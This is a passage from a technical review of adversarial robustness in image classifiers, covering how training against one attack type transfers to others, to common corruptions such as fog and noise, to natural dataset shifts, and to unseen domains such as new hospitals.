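| 600 | 79.6% | 0.25 | 79.3% |
| 1,200 | 72.6% | 0.5 | 72.8% |
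| 2,400 | 59.1% | 1 | 34.8% |
| 4,800 | 19.9% | 2 | 1.1% |

With pixel values from 0 to 255, a JPEG attack with a budget of 1 is much stronger than an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2,400, although the two should be about equally strong judging by the first two rows. Kang and colleagues therefore draw only conclusions that would hold however the budgets were rescaled, mostly by comparing networks within columns, over the whole range.

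### What carried over between the five types

Kang and colleagues compared networks trained against ℓ2 attacks with budgets from 300 to 4,800 and networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks with budgets from 1 to 16. The ℓ2-trained networks were slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attack but more accurate under all the other attacks tested. Most research at the time trained and tested against ℓ∞ attacks.

Elastic training transferred much less well. At budgets of 4 and above, it generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other type. The early version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* measures this with a score that compares a network's accuracy against an attack with that of networks trained against it, over six calibrated budgets. A score of 100 means the network does as well as those trained against the attack.

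| Training | Score against the attack used in training | Score against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, budget 76,500 | 70 | 50 |
| ℓ1, budget 153,000 | 81 | 54 |
| ℓ1, budget 306,000 | 87 | 59 |
| Elastic, budget 2 | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic, budget 4 | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic, budget 8 | 91 | 31 |

Stronger ℓ1 training improved both scores, while stronger elastic training improved one and lowered the other. But even the strongest elastic training was far better than no adversarial training, since a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored only about 3 against ℓ∞. The decline came from making elastic training too strong, which a test at a single training budget would not have revealed.

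Training with too large an ℓ∞ budget can also make a network less robust to other attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* averages the scores for six other attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise that the attacker can shape. Up to an ℓ∞ training budget of 4, both the ℓ∞ score and this average rose. From 8 upwards, the ℓ∞ score kept rising while the average fell. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would therefore have chosen a network that was less robust, on average, to the other six.

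Training against ℓ2 attacks raised the average score from 14.0 to 50.7. Networks trained against a particular attack scored above 80 on it, and often above 90, so ℓ2 training closed roughly half the gap. It helped even against elastic warping and snow, which have little in common with small ℓ2 changes, but not against fog. Training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

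### A larger set of unforeseen attacks

The group later replaced its six test attacks with a more varied set. The latest version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) provides 19 attacks that do not limit pixel changes by a norm, 18 of them new. It also covers much newer networks, some from 2023. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses eight of the attacks on all ImageNet categories.

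Each attack is a function A that combines the image x with a list of adjustable numbers δ. In the wood attack, for example, these numbers control rings like those in a plank, which the attack lays over the photograph. The allowed images are

$$S_x = \{A(x, \delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The attacker has full access to the network and uses projected gradient descent to find a harmful δ. The norm limits the settings of the pattern, not the resulting change to the pixels. The other seven attacks use JPEG changes, elastic warping, pixelation, snow, striped (Gabor) noise, overlaid coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope") and shifted colour bands ("glitch"). Kaufmann and colleagues checked that human volunteers could still recognise the pictures at the medium strength used for the main results.

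The overall score is the average robust accuracy over the eight attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_A, f)$$

Here Acc is the accuracy of network f under attack A at that attack's chosen budget ε_A. The rules forbid developers to train on any of the test attacks. These are some of the results:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | JPEG | Snow | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Average of all eight attacks |
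|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, against ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, against ℓ2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, against ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
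| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 27.7% |

Kaufmann and colleagues again recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ as a baseline, because the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averages 13.9% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.0%. All of that advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2-trained one 10.2%. On CIFAR-10, with a very large set of computer-generated training images, the two kinds of training also scored almost the same, 51.5% for ℓ∞ and 51.2% for ℓ2. The averages therefore overstate the case for ℓ2, at least for these attacks.

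DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images without adversarial training, had the best average. Such networks rarely keep 15.3% accuracy at this ℓ∞ budget, so the attacks may have worked less well on it than on the others. But other networks without adversarial training also did well. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from the original ConvNeXt in one of its layers and in first learning from unlabeled images. It was more robust than the original at each of three sizes. At the middle size, for example, it averaged 14.9% and the original averaged 9.7%.

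Large networks can therefore become more robust to unforeseen attacks without training on any attack. Adversarial training can also improve this robustness. For the middle-sized original ConvNeXt, average accuracy under unforeseen attacks was 9.7% after ordinary training and 22.3% after training against ℓ∞ attacks, although clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 76.1%. This comparison is better evidence of robustness transfer than one between a ResNet and DINOv2 because the design and size are the same.

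### Training methods that generalise better

Adding varied but unattacked images to adversarial training can improve both clean accuracy and robustness to unforeseen attacks. PixMix, for example, blends training images with complex patterns such as fractals. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues found that networks averaged 15.0% accuracy under unforeseen attacks when trained with PixMix alone, 37.3% when trained only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and 45.1% when trained with both. Adding PixMix to ℓ∞ training also raised clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

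Perceptual adversarial training tries to cover many attacks with one budget. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed it in 2020. Their idea is to allow any change that leaves the image looking similar to a person, whether the change is a warp, a new colour or added noise. Since nobody can ask a person about every candidate image during training, the method estimates similarity from the activity inside an image classifier:

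$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here φ(x) lists the scaled activity of the classifier's layers when it processes x. Two images count as similar if they produce nearly the same activity, even if their pixels differ a lot. During training, the attacker looks for the most harmful image among those similar to the original.

On a 100-category version of ImageNet-UA, a ResNet-50 trained in this way averaged 26.2%, against 22.6% for the best ℓp-trained network. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the 26.2% to 29.5%. The perceptual budget therefore helps against attacks absent from training, but it is far from covering them all. One likely reason is that flaws in the classifier used to compute the distance carry over to the distance itself. If that classifier reacts strongly to a pattern that people ignore, the method counts a harmless change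 as a large one and doesn't train on it.

Kaufmann and colleagues report a much larger gain from an existing method that learns which noise to add in training so that a network resists attacks under several ℓp norms. They report a CIFAR-10 average of 51.1% with this method, compared with 21.4% for the best ℓp-trained network. But elsewhere in the paper, ℓp-trained networks of the same design average between 41.5% and 51.5%, so the improvement is probably much smaller.

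An average can also hide complete failure against one attack. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) compares 16 defended models under nine attack types at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types include ℓp changes, spatial transformations and colour changes. Average robustness had improved with newer defences, but every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. Judging a model by its worst attack is a severe standard, since a single attack type at a high strength is enough to fail it, but it is the relevant standard if an attacker can choose among all 180.

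### Attacks that help or harm when used in training

Some attacks may be better to train on than others. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, made a grid for CIFAR-10 that records changes in accuracy. They started with a small ResNet already trained against ℓ∞. They then trained it further on 11 attack types in sequence, with three passes through the data for each, and measured how each stage changed its robust accuracy. Averaged over all 11 test attacks, including the one used in that stage, the changes were:

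| Attack used in training | Average change in robust accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gabor noise | +6.5 |
| ℓ1 | +5.3 |
| ℓ∞ | +2.8 |
| ℓ2 | +1.8 |
| Elastic | −0.3 |
| Blur | −0.5 |
| Fog | −2.0 |
| Snow | −3.4 |
| Pixelation | −4.6 |
| JPEG | −9.0 |
| Wood | −10.8 |

Wang and colleagues describe JPEG as the most harmful, but their figures for wood add up to a larger loss.

The results in the grid match those of Kang and colleagues on several points. Training against ℓ2 attacks lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. Training against ℓp attacks helped against most other attacks, while training against most of the others tended to reduce ℓp robustness. The results differ in that elastic training was almost neutral on average in the grid, and ℓ2 training was less useful than ℓ1 or ℓ∞ training. Kang and colleagues also do not single out JPEG training as harmful.

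The two studies used different images and networks, but the order of training may matter more. Kang and colleagues trained a separate network on each attack, whereas each stage here continued training the network from the previous stage. A stage that follows a harmful one can produce a large gain just by restoring lost robustness, while a stage that follows several helpful ones can produce a larger loss because the network has more robustness to lose. Gabor training came soon after pixelation and snow, which had both reduced robustness, while wood came straight after the three norms, which had all increased it. The training was also unstable, since pixelation training lowered accuracy even under pixelation attacks. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Gabor noise is a good attack to train on in general, or that wood patterns are a bad one.

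Wang and colleagues themselves blame how far the parameters move. Suppose a network has trained against one attack and now trains against another, which moves its parameters by Δθ. The average loss under the two attacks then changes by at most about

$$-\|g\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

Here g is the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between g and the gradient for the new attack alone, and λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. The first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and it grows in proportion to the distance. The second is the possible cost of overshooting, and it grows with the square of the distance. If ψ is below 90°, a short move helps on average, but the bound guarantees an improvement only while

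$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\|g\|\cos\psi}{\lambda}$$

On this account, a network may be able to be robust to both attacks, and it loses its robustness to the first only because it trains on the second for too long without a break.

Mixing the attacks avoided most of the harm, as expected. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 21 attack types, switching between them at every step. They chose the next type with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which favors attack types if training on them reduces the loss under those attacks and others, but also tries neglected types from time to time. On CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy rose from 33.5% to 51.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.3%.

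Most of the improvement came from including the attacks at all, rather than from the bandit's choices among them. Choosing attack types at random gave 51.4% in the same time, and computing all 21 attacks at every step gave 52.1% but took about 20 times as long. When Wang and colleagues added the non-ℓp attacks a few at a time, robustness to some groups clearly improved once those groups were included in training, while ℓp robustness declined slightly.

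Their results on *MultiRobustBench* give less support to the idea that training on enough attack types produces general robustness. The benchmark's score measures how close a model comes to networks trained for each attack. With the same network design, training on 21 attack types scored 51.9, while E-AT, Croce and Hein's fast method for training against several norms, scored 52.2. On a ResNet-50, perceptual adversarial training scored 58.5, while training on the 21 types scored 57.2 and used about a fifth of the computation.

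### One general robustness or several

The grids do not fit a single scale of robustness. In the ImageNet-UA results, the ℓ∞-trained ViT-base and DINOv2 have similar averages, 25.8% and 27.7%, but the ViT is 38 points more accurate than DINOv2 under the JPEG attack and 38 points less accurate under the kaleidoscope attack. Poorly calibrated attacks can't explain this reversal, because each comparison puts both networks under the same attack at the same budget.

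However, robustness to ℓp changes and robustness to unforeseen attacks were correlated across the networks that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. Training a ResNet-50 against ℓ2 changes alone raised its accuracy under all eight unforeseen attacks, though only from 0.0% to 0.3% under kaleidoscope. The most plausible explanation is that attacks fall into overlapping groups. Small pixel changes, JPEG changes and snow seem to have much in common, while robustness to elastic warping and overlaid polygons seems to depend more on something that large networks can acquire without adversarial training.

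A bad result under one attack is therefore a proxy mainly for results under similar attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely under small ℓ∞ changes and JPEG changes, but it withstands elastic warping far better than the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, with 39.1% accuracy compared with 11.8%.

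## Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions and natural shifts

Adversarial robustness would be most useful as a proxy for general robustness where nobody is attacking. Someone choosing a network for a roadside camera, for example, might want to use its robust accuracy to predict how it will do in fog or on photographs unlike its training data. The evidence that this works is mixed. Adversarial training helps with noise and some kinds of blur but makes networks worse in fog. It helps most when training uses perturbation budgets far smaller than usual. It mostly lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs from a new source.

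### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test for corruptions. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network performs on changes that were absent from its training data.

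Since some corruptions are much harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network's errors with those of AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here E is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, and mCE stands for mean corruption error. A score of 100% means a network does as badly as AlexNet, and lower scores are better.

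ResNet-50's score of 76.7% means it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate on clean images is also much lower, at 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measure how much corruption raises a network's error rate above its clean error rate, again relative to AlexNet. On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. It makes fewer errors on corrupted images because it makes fewer errors in general. Much of the disagreement over adversarial training is about whether and how studies separate robustness to corruption from general accuracy.

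Hendrycks and Dietterich also found an early hint in favour of the proxy claim. They tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence against small ℓ∞ changes that other researchers soon broke. In a companion test, they gave a network a sequence of slightly different versions of an image and counted how often its answer changed from one to the next. On a small version of ImageNet, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with this defence cut these changes by 41%, so training that fails to stop an attacker can apparently still make a network's answers more stable when nobody is attacking.

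### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies vary slowly across the picture, like the gradual darkening of a sky, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, sort corruptions by the frequencies they change. If C(x) is the corrupted image and H is a filter that keeps only the highest frequencies, the high-frequency share of the corruption is

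$$\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|_2^2}{\|C(x)-x\|_2^2}$$

Random noise has a large share of its energy at high frequencies, at least compared with natural images. Many kinds of blur also largely affect high frequencies, because they remove fine detail. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. If so, it should help with noise and blur but hurt performance in fog.

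They tested networks on noise of a fixed ℓ2 length, filtered to contain only some frequencies. When the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network was far better. The pattern on CIFAR-10-C is less tidy. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five severities, along with those of a network trained on images with Gaussian noise:

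| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
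| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

The adversarially trained network beat the ordinary one on eight corruptions and lost on seven, and its average accuracy was almost four points higher. Yet its mean corruption error was 108%, worse than the ordinary network's 100%. This measure averages the ratios of a network's error rates to those of a baseline, which here was the ordinary network instead of AlexNet. The error rate nearly tripled in fog, from 10% to 27%, and roughly halved under glass blur, from 43% to 20%. Averaging such ratios gives most weight to corruptions that the ordinary network already handled well. The same experiment could therefore count as a success or a failure of adversarial training, depending on the measure.

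Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy on unaltered images by nine points, and fog was the only corruption on which accuracy fell further. The five-point drop on contrast is smaller than the drop on unaltered images, so it could reflect a generally less accurate network rather than any special sensitivity to contrast. Training on noise gives much better evidence for the frequency account, because it lowered accuracy by less than three points on unaltered images but by 25 on contrast and 18 on fog.

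Frequency alone does not fully predict whether training on noise will help with a corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. They suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because natural images have little of their content there, but needs the low ones.

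The frequency account also helps predict how an attacker would respond to a defence. Attacks on the ordinary network had a larger share of high frequencies than natural images do. Attacks on the adversarially trained network shifted towards low frequencies, giving them a frequency mix similar to that of natural images. Defences that only remove high frequencies, such as JPEG compression, should therefore fail, because an attacker can look for errors among the remaining frequencies.

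Training on more varied images worked better than either method in the table. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, which its designers tuned only for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes those. It still averaged 86.1% accuracy on the corrupted images, with a mean corruption error of 64%, and beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation.

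### A finding of independence

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, answer their own question with a yes. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet pictures into five broad groups, such as birds and dogs. For each perturbation they divided the accuracy on altered images by the accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means the perturbation does no damage. These are their scores for the ordinary network and for one trained against projected gradient descent:

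| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Periodic artefacts | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The averages are identical because adversarial training had large effects in both directions that happened to cancel, so "independent" is the wrong word for the result. The effects on noise and contrast match the directions Yin and colleagues found. A loss of clean accuracy can't explain the contrast result here, because the score divides it out.

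The cancellation depends on which perturbations are included. Laugros and colleagues kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because training a network on any one noise protected it against the others, and the same was true of blurs. This sensibly avoids counting the same thing several times. But ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs among its 15 corruptions. Counting noise three times and blur four times in the table above would give averages of 0.83 for ordinary training and 0.88 for adversarial training, so adversarial training would appear to help.

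Their evidence in the other direction, on whether training on corruptions protects against attack, is much stronger. They trained a network on all ten everyday perturbations, which raised its average score from 0.85 to 0.97. Under white-box attack with projected gradient descent, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network. A good corruption score is therefore not a sign of adversarial robustness.

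### How the budget changes the answer

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images if the perturbation budget is small enough. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of ℓ∞ budgets and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with the standard budget of 8/255, and 82.7% with a budget of 1/255. By 2021 most researchers who had studied the question believed that adversarial training either didn't help with corruptions or reduced accuracy on them, which fits the result at 8/255. Kireev and colleagues point out that the earlier studies had mostly used networks that others had trained to resist attacks, without asking which budget would suit corruptions.

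Their explanation is that a network trained at a large budget loses so much accuracy on clean images that its accuracy on corrupted ones falls too. At 1/255, clean accuracy was 93.3%, down only slightly from 95.1%, and the gap between clean and corrupted images had shrunk from about 20 points to under 11. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, trained at 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 84%. If the network here had a similar clean accuracy at that budget, its gap was about ten points, almost the same as at 1/255. Raising the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 would then have added almost no resistance to corruptions, while lowering accuracy by about nine points on both clean and corrupted images.

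This largely reconciles the results of Kireev and colleagues with those of Laugros and colleagues. Laugros and colleagues chose a random budget for each training image, from about 1.3/255 to 12.8/255, so most of their attacks were several times larger than the best budget for corruptions. At budgets of that size, Kireev and colleagues also found no benefit on average. The match is imperfect because the two studies used different images, perturbations and scores, and Laugros and colleagues did not test whether a smaller budget would help.

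This counts against the proxy claim as people usually apply it. Researchers normally compare networks by robust accuracy at 8/255. In Hou and Liu's tests, a ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 did far worse at that budget than one trained at 8/255, so anyone using that score to choose a network for bad weather would probably have chosen the wrong one.

Robustness to corruptions improved most at a budget of 1/255, which also casts doubt on one inference from the work on bugs and features. Crawford and colleagues found that at this budget most successful attacks on an ordinary network exploit bugs specific to that network, which suggested that robustness gained at such a small budget would not extend far. Adversarial training may change a network's features even at 1/255, or the bugs may matter more in noise than expected. Nobody has measured which explanation holds in these networks.

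Kireev and colleagues got slightly better results with ℓ2 training, reaching 83.4% accuracy on the corrupted images at a budget of 0.1. The corruptions have ℓ2 lengths about ten times that budget, so training on tiny changes protected against much larger ones. It does not do this for attacks, against which robustness falls quickly beyond the training budget. The likely reason also explains Ford and colleagues' results on Gaussian noise. When the decision boundary moves a little further from an image, a random change has to be much longer to cross it.

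Training directly on noise can be brittle by comparison. When Kireev and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.05 to every training image, the network's loss was lowest at about that noise strength and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Random noise of a given σ nearly always has about the same length, so the network almost never saw weaker noise during training. Leaving half of the training images unaltered raised accuracy on the corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem because it guards against every change up to the budget.

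Even with the best budget, three limitations remain:

- ℓ2 training improved the average for each of the four groups of corruptions, but accuracy in fog and under changed contrast still fell. So did it with every other method in that comparison.
- On a 100-category version of ImageNet, the gain nearly vanished. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% after ordinary training, 47.7% after ℓ∞ training and 48.4% after ℓ2 training.
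- Augmentation does more. AugMix, which blends several ordinary transformations of each training image, reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C in its full version, and 59.3% on the ImageNet version.

Adversarial training can still improve results when combined with augmentation. Kireev and colleagues devised a variant that requires little compute. It approximates a perceptual budget by changing the activity inside the network's layers as well as the pixels. Adding it to the full version of AugMix raised the two figures to 89.6% and 61.1%. A small amount of adversarial training also made the networks' confidence match their accuracy more closely. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average gap between the two fell from 16.6% to 10.8%.

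### New photographs

Every corruption in ImageNet-C is a formula applied to an existing picture. The pictures a camera takes in use vary in ways that are harder to define, with different objects, backgrounds and lighting. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on many artificial shifts and seven natural ones, which use only unmodified images. One of the natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Classifiers do worse on it than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both.

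Among 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method, accuracy on the original test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. A network that does better than another on a shifted test may therefore just be more accurate overall. Effective robustness removes this effect. It is the accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

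Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the curve that best fits the ordinary networks. Taori and colleagues also use relative robustness, which is the change in acc₂ that a training method causes.

Suppose that ordinary networks with 76% accuracy on the standard test usually get 64% on a shifted one, and that those with 60% usually get 45%. Adversarial training takes one network from 76% and 64% to 60% and 52%. Its effective robustness is 52 − 45 = +7 points, measured against ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy. Its relative robustness is 52 − 64 = −12 points, measured against the same network before adversarial training. The shift now lowers its accuracy by 8 points instead of 12, but it is less accurate on both tests than it was before.

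Adversarially trained networks showed this pattern on the two natural shifts where one would most expect them to do well. These consist of short runs of video frames that look nearly the same to people. The score uses whichever nearby frame the network handles worst, so the camera supplies the small changes and the tester picks the most harmful. These are the averages, in percentage points:

| Video test | Effective robustness of adversarially trained networks | Relative robustness (ResNet-50 only) |
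|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 | −0.7 |

The positive figures are evidence for the proxy claim, because nobody computed these changes to fool a network. Resistance to small artificial changes carries over to small natural ones. But the ordinary ResNet-50 was more accurate on the worst frame.

Taori and colleagues found much less benefit for shifts between whole datasets. On ImageNetV2 and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, nearly all networks scored about as well as their standard ImageNet accuracy would predict, whatever their designers had done to make them robust. Robustness to artificial changes, adversarial or not, predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

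Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and its gains on the dataset shifts were small. In a selection that Taori and colleagues highlight, networks trained on extra data, including one trained on a billion Instagram pictures, had effective robustness between 1.1 and 2.1 points. The exception was a network trained on 300 million images, which had −0.2.

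Later results with large pretrained models also suggest that robustness depends on the training data. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2021 model, trained on a very large set of captioned images, that handled several kinds of shift much better, including corruptions. DINOv2 fits the same pattern, since it did well against unforeseen attacks without any adversarial training. The exact figures for adversarial training in this section all come from smaller networks built by 2022 and may not hold for large pretrained models. Comparisons need to correct for clean accuracy whatever the model's size.

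### Robust accuracy in a new domain

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) examines whether a network that resists attacks on familiar kinds of images also resists them on unfamiliar ones. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several domains at once and tested them on a domain not used in training. With the PACS dataset, for example, a network might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then tested on sketches.

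Their medical case uses CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. The network has to say whether an image contains a tumour. It learns from four hospitals and then takes the test on images from the fifth. The next table gives the results under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, which was also the training budget:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, familiar domains | Robust accuracy, familiar domains | Clean accuracy, unseen domain | Robust accuracy, unseen domain |
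|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ordinary | 94.7% | 1.6% | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| PACS, adversarial | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome, ordinary | 77.1% | 0.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| OfficeHome, adversarial | 72.0% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| VLCS, ordinary | 84.3% | 0.0% | 74.6% | 0.0% |
| VLCS, adversarial | 79.7% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita, ordinary | 86.7% | 0.0% | 44.1% | 0.0% |
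| TerraIncognita, adversarial | 71.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| CAMELYON17, ordinary | 97.5% | 0.4% | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| CAMELYON17, adversarial | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |

Adversarial training never improved clean accuracy in the unseen domain. This surprised Alhamoud and colleagues, because earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks make better starting points for new tasks. In that work, though, the network could train further on examples of the new task, which is not allowed in this test.

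Robust accuracy carried over much better. In PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, it fell mostly because the network classified fewer of the new images correctly even without an attack. Of the PACS images it got right without an attack, it still got 82% right under attack in the familiar domains and 75% in the unseen one. The exception was TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, where this share fell from 74% to 14%. The network lost nearly all of its robustness there, as well as most of its accuracy.

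Robust accuracy on familiar images was also a fair guide to which training method would do better elsewhere. A second method, TRADES, penalises any difference between a network's answers to the clean and the attacked image. It had higher robust accuracy than the first method in both the familiar and the unseen domains of all five datasets. With only two methods, and some differences small enough to be chance, this is limited evidence that robust accuracy on familiar images can help rank methods. It doesn't predict how accurate a method will be in an unseen domain. On TerraIncognita, robust accuracy was 52.9% in the familiar domains and 4% outside them.

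How different the new images look doesn't predict how well robustness carries over to them either. Alhamoud and colleagues measured the visual distance between each PACS domain and the other three, and compared it with how well certified robustness carried over. Certified robustness is robustness one can prove, here by averaging the network's answers over many randomly altered copies of an image. Photographs were the furthest from the other domains, yet certified robustness to small translations was slightly higher on them than on the training images.

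The hospital result is the most encouraging in the table, but it also needs the most caution. In the unseen hospital, the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy was within about two points of the ordinary network's, and robust accuracy rose from almost zero to 61%. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that differences between hospitals may resemble small pixel changes, which would explain why adversarial training reduced clean accuracy so little. But robust accuracy fell by 22 points between the familiar hospitals and the new one, while clean accuracy fell by only four, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy on its own images would see almost nothing wrong. Certified accuracy for pixel changes also dropped about four times as much as it did on PACS.

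## When hardening against one attack creates another weakness

Adversarial training can make a network worse in ways that robust accuracy doesn't measure. The network may make more errors in fog or against attacks under a different norm. It may also develop new weaknesses, such as ignoring changes that alter the right answer, revealing whose data it learned from, or picking up a hidden trigger that someone planted in its training data. These cases count against the proxy claim because the network with the better robust accuracy is the more exposed one.

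### Ignoring changes that matter

Robustness tests assume that a small change to an input doesn't change its correct label. When it does, a network that still gives the original label is wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues called these failures invariance adversarial examples in 2019. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found that hardening a network makes it more prone to them. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly robust classifier still labels it a 3.

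Let f(x) be the network's label for an image and O(x) the label people give it. For an image x that the network gets right, and a changed image x* within the budget, the two kinds of failure are

$$\text{too sensitive: } f(x^*) \ne f(x),\;\; O(x^*) = O(x) \qquad \text{too invariant: } f(x^*) = f(x),\;\; O(x^*) \ne O(x)$$

Every image has a smallest change that turns it into a picture of something else. If the training budget is larger than that change, a network that is robust over the whole budget must misclassify the new picture. If the budget is smaller, the network may still fail on larger changes that people consider harmless. A single budget could prevent both failures only if every harmless change were smaller than every meaningful one, which isn't true under ℓp norms. In one ImageNet picture, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same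 size is imperceptible. Finding a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could label any image by picking the nearest of one example per class.

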